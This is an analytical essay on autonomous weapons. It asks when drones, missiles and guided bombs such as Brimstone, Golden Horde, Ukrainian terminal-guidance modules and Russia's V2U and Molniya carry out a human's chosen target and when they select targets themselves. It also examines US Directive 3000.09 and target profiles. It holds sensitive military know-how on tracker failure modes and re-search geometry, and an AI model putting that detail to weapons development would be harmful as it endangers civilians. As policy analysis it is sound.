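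Air defence is different because new targets are expected. Pytlak and colleagues address the dynamic version of the problem, in which the computer recalculates after each round, because threats appear at random times. An officer who switches on such a defence therefore approves a rule about incoming objects rather than a list of specific targets.

### Salvo missiles and networked bombs

The human's part in choosing a target can vary even with a single weapon. According to CSIS, a pilot can designate a target for Brimstone, a British missile with a radar seeker, before release, or the missile can search a set area for vehicles. When the missile searches, the pilot approves an area and a kind of target rather than a specific target.

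In a trial on 29 May 2013, the manufacturer MBDA fired three Brimstones in less than a second at a simulated attack formation of five boats. Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013) carries a company statement praising the missile for hitting several vessels after a single button push, without anyone having to designate each one. The operator approved an attack on the formation, but three missiles could not hit all five boats separately, so the missiles selected which boats to attack.

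Missiles that choose independently also risk choosing the same boat. If each of three missiles picked one of five boats at random, all three would pick different boats only 48 per cent of the time. Army Technology reports that Brimstone's onboard algorithms reduce this risk. A presentation to the Precision Strike Association (2006) shows a simple method for attacking a column of vehicles, in which the order of release determines which place in the line each missile attacks. The missiles need not communicate, but each is assigned a position rather than a particular vehicle. If another vehicle that matches the target profile joined the front of the column, the target of every missile that counts from the front would change.

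The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that communicate with each other. In December 2020 an F-16 released two of them, and they detected a GPS jammer. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* says that the bombs applied rules loaded by a mission planner and identified two targets that ranked above the jammer. A software fault then kept the new targets' locations from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs fell on a fail-safe location.

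Four bombs did better in a February 2021 test. They identified a target that appeared during the mission, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*. Humans had approved the rules and priorities in advance, but the laboratory does not specify whether they had also approved each target.

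The laboratory calls these weapons semi-autonomous because they follow predefined rules and use only approved "plays", or group behaviours. This is a weak reason, because every weapon that searches for targets follows rules written beforehand, and the US definition depends on whether an operator selected the target or group of targets. The final test, in May 2021, supports the label better. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes how a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. If a person checks such a target before sending it, the bombs can redistribute themselves without selecting the new target themselves.

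### Drone groups in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have used this kind of coordination in combat. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a night attack in which three drones coordinated the timing of their strike on a Russian position between themselves, as summarised in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). One drone scouted, identified the target and plotted a route, while the other two attacked and determined when to release their bombs. The software came from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had launched up to eight together.

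What the operator has approved depends on when they give the order to attack. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, an operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". If the operator gives the command after seeing the position, the drones are sharing out an attack on an acquired target. If the operator gives it beforehand, they have approved only a zone and a description, and the drones select the target.

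Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, has since described the company's approach in terms that suggest a person gives the command before the drones find their targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, quotes an example in which ten drones are told to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in an area. Kupriienko compares this to a "kill box" in NATO doctrine and says that the person who assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians there. He also says that the drones do not decide independently what to do, because they work within predefined priorities. But a priority for tanks in general does not identify a particular tank, so by this account the drones choose individual targets as well as the order of the shots.

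In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko says the drones can also "exchange the targets" and match their payloads to them. If a human approved every target, the exchange only changes which drone attacks which target, but if the drones found the targets themselves, they are exchanging targets that no human selected.

Such groups remain small in combat. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) judged in August that swarms were still used on a tactical scale, although Kupriienko says that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones. *Drone Swarms* also noted that large Russian drone raids mostly follow routes assigned in advance, which means that planners share out the targets before launch. TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* quoted a US official as saying that the LUCAS attack drone allows "autonomous coordination",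 but Task & Purpose reported that it was unclear how American forces had used the drones against Iran in 2026. More coordinated drones may follow, since Janes reported in April that thousands of planned drones will be able to run Auterion's software.

Kupriienko says that a human can intervene when one drone goes wrong but that this is impossible with a swarm. An operator could presumably still order all the drones to break off, if the radio link worked, but could not follow and correct each one. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) argues that designers decide where human judgement enters when they choose how a group combines its decisions. Investigators can trace who approved what if each drone needs its own human confirmation, but responsibility is spread across the whole attack if the group succeeds when enough drones get through.

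A group of drones can coordinate its flight without sharing out targets. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a cargo system in which software plans routes for all the drones and prevents collisions, while the operator switches between them and takes manual control in the final minutes. An attack could work the same way, with a human confirming each target and flying the last stretch. But one person can fly only one drone at a time, so the drones would have to arrive one after another, and the attacker would lose the advantage of striking every target at once.

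## Keeping hold of an acquired target after launch

A pilot who flies a drone to its target needs a working radio link, and the link is most likely to fail just before the strike. Hills and the curve of the Earth block the signal as the drone descends. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, also describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. One remedy is to let the weapon finish the attack alone, as fire-and-forget missiles have done for decades. This is execution as long as the weapon strikes the target the human chose.

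A weapon keeps hold of an acquired target after launch only while an unbroken link connects the target the human identified to the object the weapon is tracking. For a building, accurate coordinates can provide that link, because the building will not move. A truck needs continuous tracking, with any gap too short for another vehicle to have taken its place.

### Before launch, after launch and on the screen

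In lock-on before launch, the weapon's own sensor starts tracking the target before the weapon leaves its launcher. For example, a soldier with a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile looks through the missile's sensor, frames a tank in the sight and fires once the missile has locked on. Before firing, the soldier can check that the missile is tracking the tank they identified. But the soldier has to be within sight of the tank, whose crew may shoot first.

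In lock-on after launch, the munition finds its target with its own sensor only after someone has fired it. It flies to where the target should be, switches on the sensor and looks for a match. The launcher can stay behind a hill or far away, but nobody can check what the munition has locked onto unless it sends back a picture.

This mode can still preserve the link. Suppose a fighter's radar is tracking a bomber and sends the bomber's position to a missile in flight. If the position is accurate to 500 metres and the nearest other aircraft is 10 kilometres from the bomber, the missile can find only the bomber. If nobody has updated the position for half an hour, a bomber flying at 250 metres per second could be 450 kilometres from it, and an airliner could be there instead.

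Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a future missile for air combat without communications. After launch, it turns on its seeker, the sensor that guides it, and uses image recognition to look for a target. Nobody can override it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive in 2023, compares this missile to the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service. In both cases an accountable human authorises the use of force, and the only difference is the smarter seeker.

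The comparison is persuasive about who is responsible, but the two missiles also differ in how their targets are chosen. A pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at a particular aircraft that the fighter's radar is tracking, and the fighter can keep sending the missile that aircraft's position. The imagined missile receives no updates and attacks an aircraft that its software recognises as a target. Unless the missile could find only one such aircraft, the pilot has approved a description of a target rather than a particular aircraft.

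Many Ukrainian drones use a third design, in which the operator marks the target on a screen during the flight. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The test pilot flew a drone until its camera showed a black SUV, placed a cursor over the vehicle and selected a function called "pixel lock". The pilot let go of the controls, and the drone dived at the SUV by itself until the pilot took back control at the last moment to avoid a crash. For half an hour the driver turned and sped along farm roads without escaping the drone.

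Here the drone locks on after launch, but the target is already acquired when the attack begins. The pilot triggers the attack with the command to pixel-lock, and by then a human has identified the SUV and the software is tracking it. The launch is not the trigger because the pilot may not have seen the SUV yet.

While the radio works, the pilot can still intervene. CSIS reports that with VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank during its dive. Once the radio fails, the pilot can neither correct the drone nor call it off. NORDA's early modules could fly the last 400 metres alone, and by summer 2025 a newer version could fly the last 2,000. This lets the pilot hand over control well outside the range of a local jammer, but the software then has to keep hold of the target for 80 seconds instead of 16, assuming a speed of 25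 metres per second.

### How the link breaks

A simple tracker stores a small image of the target. In each camera picture, it searches near the target's expected position for the patch that best matches the stored image, then steers towards it. The target looks larger as the drone approaches and changes shape as it turns, so the tracker has to keep updating the stored image. If it updates too slowly, it loses a truck that turns a corner, but if it updates too fast, the stored image can start to include the background or a neighbouring vehicle, and the tracker can gradually drift off the truck.

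The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose modules cost about $50 to $100, uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone, according to CSIS. A separate neural network repeatedly redraws the target's outline, which should reduce the sliding. This doesn't help if the outline is around the wrong truck, because the tracker identifies the operator's truck by following it from one picture to the next.

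A vehicle breaks this continuity when it drives under trees or behind a house. Smoke, dust and fog also break it, even when the vehicle is stationary. When two similar trucks pass each other, the stored image may match both. According to CSIS, night, snow, crowded streets and decoys such as inflatable tanks also confuse recognition software.

The NORDA test avoided nearly all of these difficulties. The New York Times notes that it took place in daylight and at low speeds, with no power lines or branches in the way, and that the SUV was alone and always in view. Half an hour of successful pursuit is good evidence that the software can follow a turning vehicle, but little evidence that it could do so on a street with traffic and parked cars.

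Sometimes the software cannot detect that it has failed. If the tracker switches from the operator's truck to a similar one, the match may remain very close, and the drone will attack the second truck without pausing or searching. This is a failure of execution, like a missile veering off course, because nobody gave the machine the task of choosing that truck. The people in it are in just as much danger as if somebody had. Engineers would have to run tests to find out how often this happens, because the weapon will not register the error.

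When the match deteriorates and the tracker registers a loss, one option is for the weapon to abort, either by crashing somewhere empty or by climbing away until a pilot regains contact. Aborting is easier to accept with a cheap drone than with a million-dollar missile. It is also the only response that cannot hit the wrong vehicle, provided that any crash site is in fact empty.

The weapon can instead fly to the target's last known position. This works well against a building, but a truck moving at 10 metres per second will be 30 metres further on after three seconds, so the weapon would do better to aim at the truck's predicted position. If the truck brakes at 2 metres per second squared as it disappears, that prediction will be wrong by 9 metres. Whether it aims at the last known position or the predicted one, the weapon attacks a place without choosing a new object, though something else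 may have moved there since the operator looked.

Or the weapon can search again, which gives it the best chance of completing the attack and the greatest freedom to attack something else.

### Three seconds and thirty seconds

How much freedom depends mainly on how long the target has been out of sight. Suppose a drone loses a vehicle that can drive at 10 metres per second in any direction. The vehicle must be inside a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the loss:

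Area after 3 s = π × (10 m/s × 3 s)² ≈ 2,800 m² ≈ 0.003 km²

Area after 30 s = π × (10 m/s × 30 s)² ≈ 283,000 m² ≈ 0.28 km²

If there are five similar vehicles per square kilometre, the expected number of wrong candidates inside the circle is:

After 3 s: 5 × 0.0028 ≈ 0.01

After 30 s: 5 × 0.283 ≈ 1.4

A gap ten times as long produces a hundred times as many wrong candidates, because the area grows with the square of the time. If the similar vehicles are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is inside the circle rises from about 1 per cent after three seconds to about 76 per cent after thirty. Software that picked at random among all the matches, including the right one, would attack the wrong vehicle less than 1 per cent of the time after three seconds and about 46 per cent of the time after thirty.

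The 46 per cent figure applies only if the original vehicle is visible again. Vehicles often disappear by driving under or behind something, and they may stay there. If they do, any match is wrong, but after thirty seconds the software would still find one about three times in four.

If better software could rule out four in five of the similar vehicles by their shape or colour, the expected number would fall from 1.4 to 0.28. A road helps less. It limits the vehicle to a 600-metre stretch after thirty seconds, but other vehicles use the road too, and at two similar ones per kilometre the expected number is still 1.2.

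An average also doesn't show where vehicles are bunched together, as in a convoy. If trucks drive 25 metres apart, the neighbours on both sides are inside the circle the target could have reached after three seconds. People on foot move more slowly but can be much closer together. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere in about 0.006 square kilometres after thirty seconds. In a town with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, that area would contain about six others.

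A designer can use the same formula to limit the search. To keep the expected number of wrong candidates below 0.1 in the original example, the weapon would have to stop searching after about eight seconds, and even that is too long for a convoy.

### Searching again

One can reasonably argue that a renewed search is always execution of the original order. A gunner who loses sight of a tank behind a barn and fires when it comes out on the other side has not chosen a new target. Likewise, the drone operator's order has not changed, because the software is searching only for the truck the operator wanted destroyed.

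A gunner ordered to shoot the tank that comes out from behind a barn recognises it by where and when it appears. If three tanks come out, the gunner has to decide which one to shoot, even though the order has not changed. Software in the same position selects a target, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it compares each vehicle with a stored description and attacks the best match.

Searching again therefore carries out the human's choice of target only while there is practically nothing else to find. Software that lost a truck three seconds ago in open country is reconnecting the track to the only plausible vehicle, but if it lost the truck thirty seconds ago among similar vehicles, it is making a new selection, even if it happens to pick the right one. The weapon is then much like one launched to look for a type of truck in that area. The people who approve the weapon should judge the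 search by what it could find, not by how a particular attack turned out.

This does make the boundary a matter of degree, with no obvious reason to stop at eight seconds rather than twelve, but operators already accept a similar uncertainty whenever they fire something that might miss. However, a bullet that misses a truck usually hits the ground, whereas a weapon that makes a mistaken match steers its explosive onto another vehicle and the people inside it. The acceptable chance of a mistaken match should therefore be much lower than that of a miss.

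Someone could set a short search time and a small search area before the trigger, and the weapon could abort if it found more than one match. Finding a single match would not be enough, because the real truck might be under the trees, so the time limit has to be the main safeguard. If the radio still works, the software can show the operator what it has found and wait for the operator to mark the target again, which would be a new human decision. The Pentagon's directive similarly bars a semi-autonomous drone that loses communications from attacking a target that no operator selected.

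Group targets are a harder case, because the operator never picked out the individual vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article treats it as uncertain whether the drones may search for the individual tanks, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement even inside a fixed area.

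The formula supports this view. Tanks that could drive at 10 metres per second for 20 minutes might be anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres. With one other tank per 10 square kilometres, that area would also contain about 45 tanks from outside the formation. These may all be lawful targets, but the commander did not approve an attack on them. Searching a smaller area would reduce their number but would also miss some of the tanks the commander meant to attack.

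### Last-stretch guidance in Ukraine

In some combat examples, the drone clearly stayed on the target its operator had chosen. In 2025, a surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones when a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, attacked with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The New York Times reports that Lipa's navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map before Lipa released the drone. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building.

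Two people had identified that building, and it could not move, so losing the radio link did not affect which target the drone hit. But it meant nobody could have called off the attack if a villager had walked in. It is also unclear whether the strike hurt any soldiers, though Lipa expected them to leave.

The best available figures on effectiveness come from CSIS, whose interviewees said that guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the success rate of small attack drones from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates are consistent, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per success and a 75 per cent rate means about 1.3.

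These figures are still estimates from soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. A drone also counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of the intended point. A captain responsible for new technology in Ukraine's Khartia brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Jamming may explain much of the difference, because a skilled pilot can do little once the picture disappears. None of these figures shows how often a drone hit a vehicle other than the one its pilot marked, which is the most important measure of whether it kept hold of its target.

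It is harder to establish how common the technology has become. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. According to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company of the same name and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production in September 2025, and The Fourth Law's founder expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months.

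That forecast was probably too optimistic. The newsletter Trench Art describes the adoption of AI for terminal guidance, the last stretch of the flight, as widespread, while The New York Times found in December 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more abundant. Both may be right, if many units have some of these drones but most drones lack the software. The technology is now cheap enough for ordinary units. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Vyriy drone in the $500 class with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

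A pilot can also keep control until impact despite jamming if the drone trails a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture and gives off no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that such drones make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Unless the cable breaks, the pilot can watch the target throughout the approach and turn the drone away if it is the wrong one. The popularity of these drones weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to adopt autonomy, though the cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly.

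Other weapons work like the Ukrainian modules. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone from the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, but Just Security notes that operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports the developers' claim that Russia's Tyuvik drone strikes on its own after an operator has determined the target. As their makers describe them, both drones belong to the class of weapons that attack acquired targets, provided that they do not look for a substitute when they lose the original.

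Operation Spiderweb is a less clear case. In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. A Business Insider headline reads "Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find and strike ...". Just Security writes that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could identify and prioritise targets and adjust their flight after losing radio contact.

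If an operator marked one bomber and the drone continued to that bomber, the software only carried out the attack. If the operator marked a row of aircraft and the drone picked one after losing contact, the software selected the individual aircraft, although the attack could still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. Either version was less risky on a military airfield than it would be on a road, because parked aircraft stay where they are and a mistaken match would probably be another military aircraft.

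### Drones reported to find their own targets

The longest-running dispute concerns the Kargu-2, an attack drone from the Turkish company STM. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the Libyan government's possible use of the drone during the country's second civil war. According to Just Security's summary of the account, the drones identified and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had acted fully autonomously. STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

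The missing data connection does not show whether a person or the Kargu-2 chose the target. The Bumblebee at Borysivka also attacked without a connection, and two people had chosen its target. In Libya, an operator may have marked a particular vehicle before each Kargu-2 lost contact, or the drone may have found one that fitted a target profile. The public evidence does not establish which happened, so Libya is at most a possible case of machines selecting people to attack.

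The evidence is stronger for Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Just Security reports that the V2U can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), however, finds that nobody has fielded a drone that performs every step itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, though the paper later refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems". The V2U can therefore probably select targets, but it is uncertain how often or how well it has done so in combat.

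On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's commands. Investigators believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station and pick its final target there by itself, for instance a propane tank.

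Ukrainian experts said they had read the drone's code and found which kinds of target it could recognise and attack. The Times photographed computers from two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people, so the account of that drone relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators. According to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets.

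The operator in the Zaporizhzhia case may already have chosen the target. If the target was the petrol station, the software only chose which part of it to hit, as a missile does when it refines its point of impact on a ship. But if the station was just a likely place to find propane tanks, the operator chose a search area and the software chose the target. The list of target types in the code fits the second reading better, though software could also use such a list to find an aim point. The drone had no antenna, so it could not transmit what it found to anyone.

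The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached its intended target because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. A drone flying alone towards a tank that a human had marked could have hit the same building, so the three deaths do not prove that the software chose the wrong target.

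## What counts as selecting a target

Even a complete record of the Zaporizhzhia operator's instructions might not show who selected the target, because armies, lawyers and campaigners use "select" to mean different things. Some mean the decision to attack one particular object. Others include the search that found the object, or the earlier decision about which kinds of object to look for.

### The American definitions

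The US Department of Defense has defined target selection twice, both times in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The original directive (2012) defines it as the "determination" that a target or a specific group of targets "is to be engaged". The January 2023 version, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls the first major update since then, defines it as the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement".

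Determining that an army will attack a tank is a decision, whereas identifying a tank may only mean recognising it. The 2023 glossary also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets" by itself, as long as an operator controls the decision to select them. The machine may thus identify a potential target, but only a person may identify a target "for engagement", and only those two words distinguish the two tasks. The drafters probably still meant a decision, since the same passage mentions "the decision to select". Read literally, though, the new wording makes it easier to argue that software has selected a tank once it has found and labelled it.

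NATO and the United States also define "target" differently. In NATO's targeting doctrine, a target can be an area, a structure, an object, a person or a group of people. The United States entered a reservation because it defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy and that commanders are considering for possible attack. Under NATO's definition a valley can be a target, so an officer who orders an attack on whatever is in the valley has arguably already selected one. Under the American definition, a tank becomes a target when someone starts to consider attacking it, and selection comes later.

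The 2012 directive allowed operators to select "specific target groups" but did not define the term. The 2023 version requires the group to be discrete, and its examples are a "particular" flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or a particular model of tank does not qualify. Without that exclusion, an operator could "select" every tank of one model in the enemy's army, and a weapon that searched for and attacked them would count as semi-autonomous. It would then not need the senior review that most new autonomous weapons do.

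How large or loosely defined a group of targets may be is still unsettled. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but he finds no clear statement of how narrowly a group must be defined. The White House had just told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and Tan wanted the update to settle the question.

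The directive has a separate rule for homing munitions that lock on after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The same missile can therefore fall into either category, depending on how its crew uses it. That is sensible, since a missile fired at a lone ship in open water has little to choose between. But the directive sets no minimum probability, and in a crowded strait even the best available procedure might leave three ships in the seeker's view.

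### When the machine suggests and the human says "Go"

Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. They object that the 2012 definition leaves the human's part unclear. They ask whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image, or can just say "Go" if the screen shows only one group of potential targets. They also ask whether a conscious thought might be enough if the operator wears a brain-computer interface.

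Suppose that software finds a tank, draws a box around it and asks for permission to attack. One operator studies the picture for a minute, compares it with a scout's report and says "Go". This operator has determined that the tank is to be attacked, and it hardly matters that the software found it, since officers have always chosen among things that other people spotted. A second operator says "Go" two seconds after the box appears, because the software is usually right. Both operators have performed the same act, and their log entries would differ only in the times. The American definition covers both because it specifies only the outcome, not how the operator reached it.

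According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision once the drone has identified a potential target. Tan reasonably takes this to mean that armies operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Whether the operator actually selects the target depends on what they can see and how long they have to look.

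Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, its target recognition or its preprocessing of raw data. If several potential targets appeared, the operator would have to take one unmistakable action to pick a target and then another to start the attack. If the information was too poor, the commander would have to hold fire.

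Requiring two actions is a small burden, and some weapons already work that way. The user of a SMASH sight, for example, locks onto a drone before pulling the trigger. The condition on information is too strict. Every radar picture is preprocessed, so a pilot could hardly ever fire at an aircraft too distant to see. A weaker condition, that the operator have some evidence besides the machine's label and enough time to use it, would keep most of the benefit. A camera picture of the tank meets this condition if the operator can make out the vehicle. A symbol on a map marked "tank, 94 per cent" does not, because an operator who sees only the symbol cannot discover that it is wrong. Saying "go" therefore counts as selecting a target when the operator could have found out that the machine's suggestion was wrong.

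### Selection as a series of filters

Sari argues that selection happens over several steps, not at one moment as the dispute over "Go" assumes. When NATO staff plan an attack in advance, they start with a large pool of candidates and remove most of them in stages. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff then find and describe candidates, and others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers decide whether each candidate is a lawful target, and some go onto a restricted list or a no-strike list. The commander approves a ranked list of the rest. Finally, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

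Each stage is a filter, and most involve both finding something out and choosing what to do about it. International law sometimes uses "select" for the choice alone. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one that endangers civilians least. Sari prefers the broad meaning, which also covers identification, because some stages, such as checking the quality of intelligence, neither discover a target nor choose one.

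Under the broad meaning, even an autonomous weapon does not select its targets entirely by itself. Before a crew launches a Harpy, people have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library of their emissions, set the required level of certainty and drawn the search area. The Harpy applies only the last filters, during its flight. Under the narrow meaning, the Harpy does all the selecting, because the definition excludes everything people did beforehand. Whether selection on the same flight counts as automated therefore depends on the definition. Sari would ask instead which filters people applied before activation and which they left to the machine.

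This way of asking also works for weapons whose settings can change. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises targets, and the operator normally assigns a target to each bomb before release. According to its maker, Rafael, the user's policy determines whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. Rafael has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. With that option on, the bomb may have to choose a target itself instead of attacking the one the operator assigned.

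Sari then imagines a similar weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would have to classify each vehicle by learned visual features, rank the matches, divide its attack among them and track each one until the strike. Both this weapon and a Harpy would count as autonomous, but people would have handed over much more to this weapon than to the Harpy. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a list of who applied which filter shows this difference.

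Counting filters would still mislead, because they differ in importance. The most important one settles which particular object the weapon will strike. People might apply nine filters out of ten and leave the machine to pick out the actual vehicle. Sari in effect accepts this by wanting to keep an exclusion in a draft text from June 2026, under which a weapon does not count as autonomous if the people conducting the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The draft comes amid a continuing argument in Geneva over the words "identify" and "select".

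### Target profiles

A machine can apply that last filter only if someone has turned it into a target profile. A 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British group that works for public scrutiny of weapons, examines such profiles and contrasts two ways of ordering force.

When an artillery crew shells a bridge at noon, a person has decided where and when the force should land, even if a computer aims the gun. Someone has already located the bridge, so the shell doesn't need a description of one. A person can instead order an attack on a type of target. They supply the description, and the weapon's sensor readings determine where and when the explosion happens.

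Landmines show how crude a profile can be. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150. An army lays anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also weigh more than 10 kilograms. Every profile approximates what its users intend to hit. A very narrow one will miss some real targets, such as a tank under a tarpaulin, and a loose one will match things they did not intend to hit.

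A commander might use a weapon that homes on engine heat to destroy armoured vehicles. If the area contains three armoured vehicles and 12 civilian cars with warm engines, and the weapon strikes one of the 15 at random, there is a four in five chance that it will hit a civilian car. Article 36 argues that commanders must understand everything a profile will match in the place where they use it, including the things they don't want to hit. This is harder when engineers build the profile with machine learning, because a person may not notice the features that trigger a false match.

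Designers could add exceptions, so that a weapon does not fire if it detects a medical emblem near the target. Article 36 worries about the effect on everyone without an emblem. Under the law, attackers must presume that people and ordinary civilian objects are protected unless there is evidence otherwise. A list of exceptions protects only what the sensor can recognise, and it makes civilians partly responsible for looking like civilians. An exception can still prevent some attacks, but it does not make up for a target profile that is too broad.

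Sari and Article 36 disagree about whether mines belong in this discussion. Sari excludes them because a mine typically reacts without applying any discriminating criteria. That seems wrong for an anti-vehicle mine, whose 150-kilogram threshold distinguishes a lorry from a pedestrian. The fact that a mine never compares candidates doesn't set it apart either, since a Harpy can dive on the first matching radar without comparing it with another. It is more consistent to accept that both weapons apply a profile that determines what they hit. Mines can still have separate rules, since a protocol to the conventional weapons treaty already covers them.

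The contrast between a place and a kind of thing also leaves out the weapons that matter most here. When the Ukrainian test pilot locked a drone onto a black SUV, the pilot specified that particular SUV, not a kind of vehicle or a place and time to strike. The drone then followed the SUV using a stored image, which works as a profile of a single object. Article 36 itself mentions a profile for recognising the sound of an individual ship. Whether a machine that uses a profile selects the target depends on how many things could match the profile while the weapon is active.

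### From one tank to any armoured vehicle

Suppose that a valley contains 20 enemy tanks and 15 other armoured vehicles, including two ambulances. Six of the tanks are driving in a column, which a commander is watching on a screen. The commander could give any of four orders:

| Order | Vehicles that fit | What the machine still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this tank | 1 | When and how to strike, and whether it is still following the same tank |
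| Attack this formation | 6 | Which vehicles belong to the formation, and which of them to strike |
| Attack any tank in this valley | 20 | Where the tanks are, whether each object really is an enemy tank, and which to strike |
| Attack any armoured vehicle | 35 in the valley, and more outside it | All of the above for every type of vehicle, whether the law protects it, and where to stop searching |

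The largest change comes between the second order and the third. The second order, by going from one tank to six, gives the machine a choice, as the CBU-105 had in Iraq, but only among vehicles the commander has seen. Under the third order, the machine can attack 14 tanks that nobody has looked at. The commander decides what kind of thing may be attacked and where, and leaves every decision about individual tanks to the machine.

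The fourth order also delegates the legal question of whether a matching vehicle is a lawful target. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a correct match is strong evidence that it is a lawful target. But "armoured vehicle" includes the two ambulances, so someone or something has to exclude them. The order also names no area, so the number of possible targets depends on how far the weapon can fly.

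The wording of an order can be misleading. If a reconnaissance team has examined all 20 tanks in a valley and no other tank can enter, "any tank in this valley" refers only to those 20 known vehicles. Allotting weapons among them would then resemble allotting weapons within any other approved list. Conversely, "this formation" can include unknown vehicles if others join the column. The important distinction is between an order that covers only vehicles someone has already examined and one that covers any vehicle fitting a description.

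### The tanks that scattered

The second order is the one in Tan's hypothetical case, in which a reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation that scatters before the drone swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, are they still executing the commander's order?

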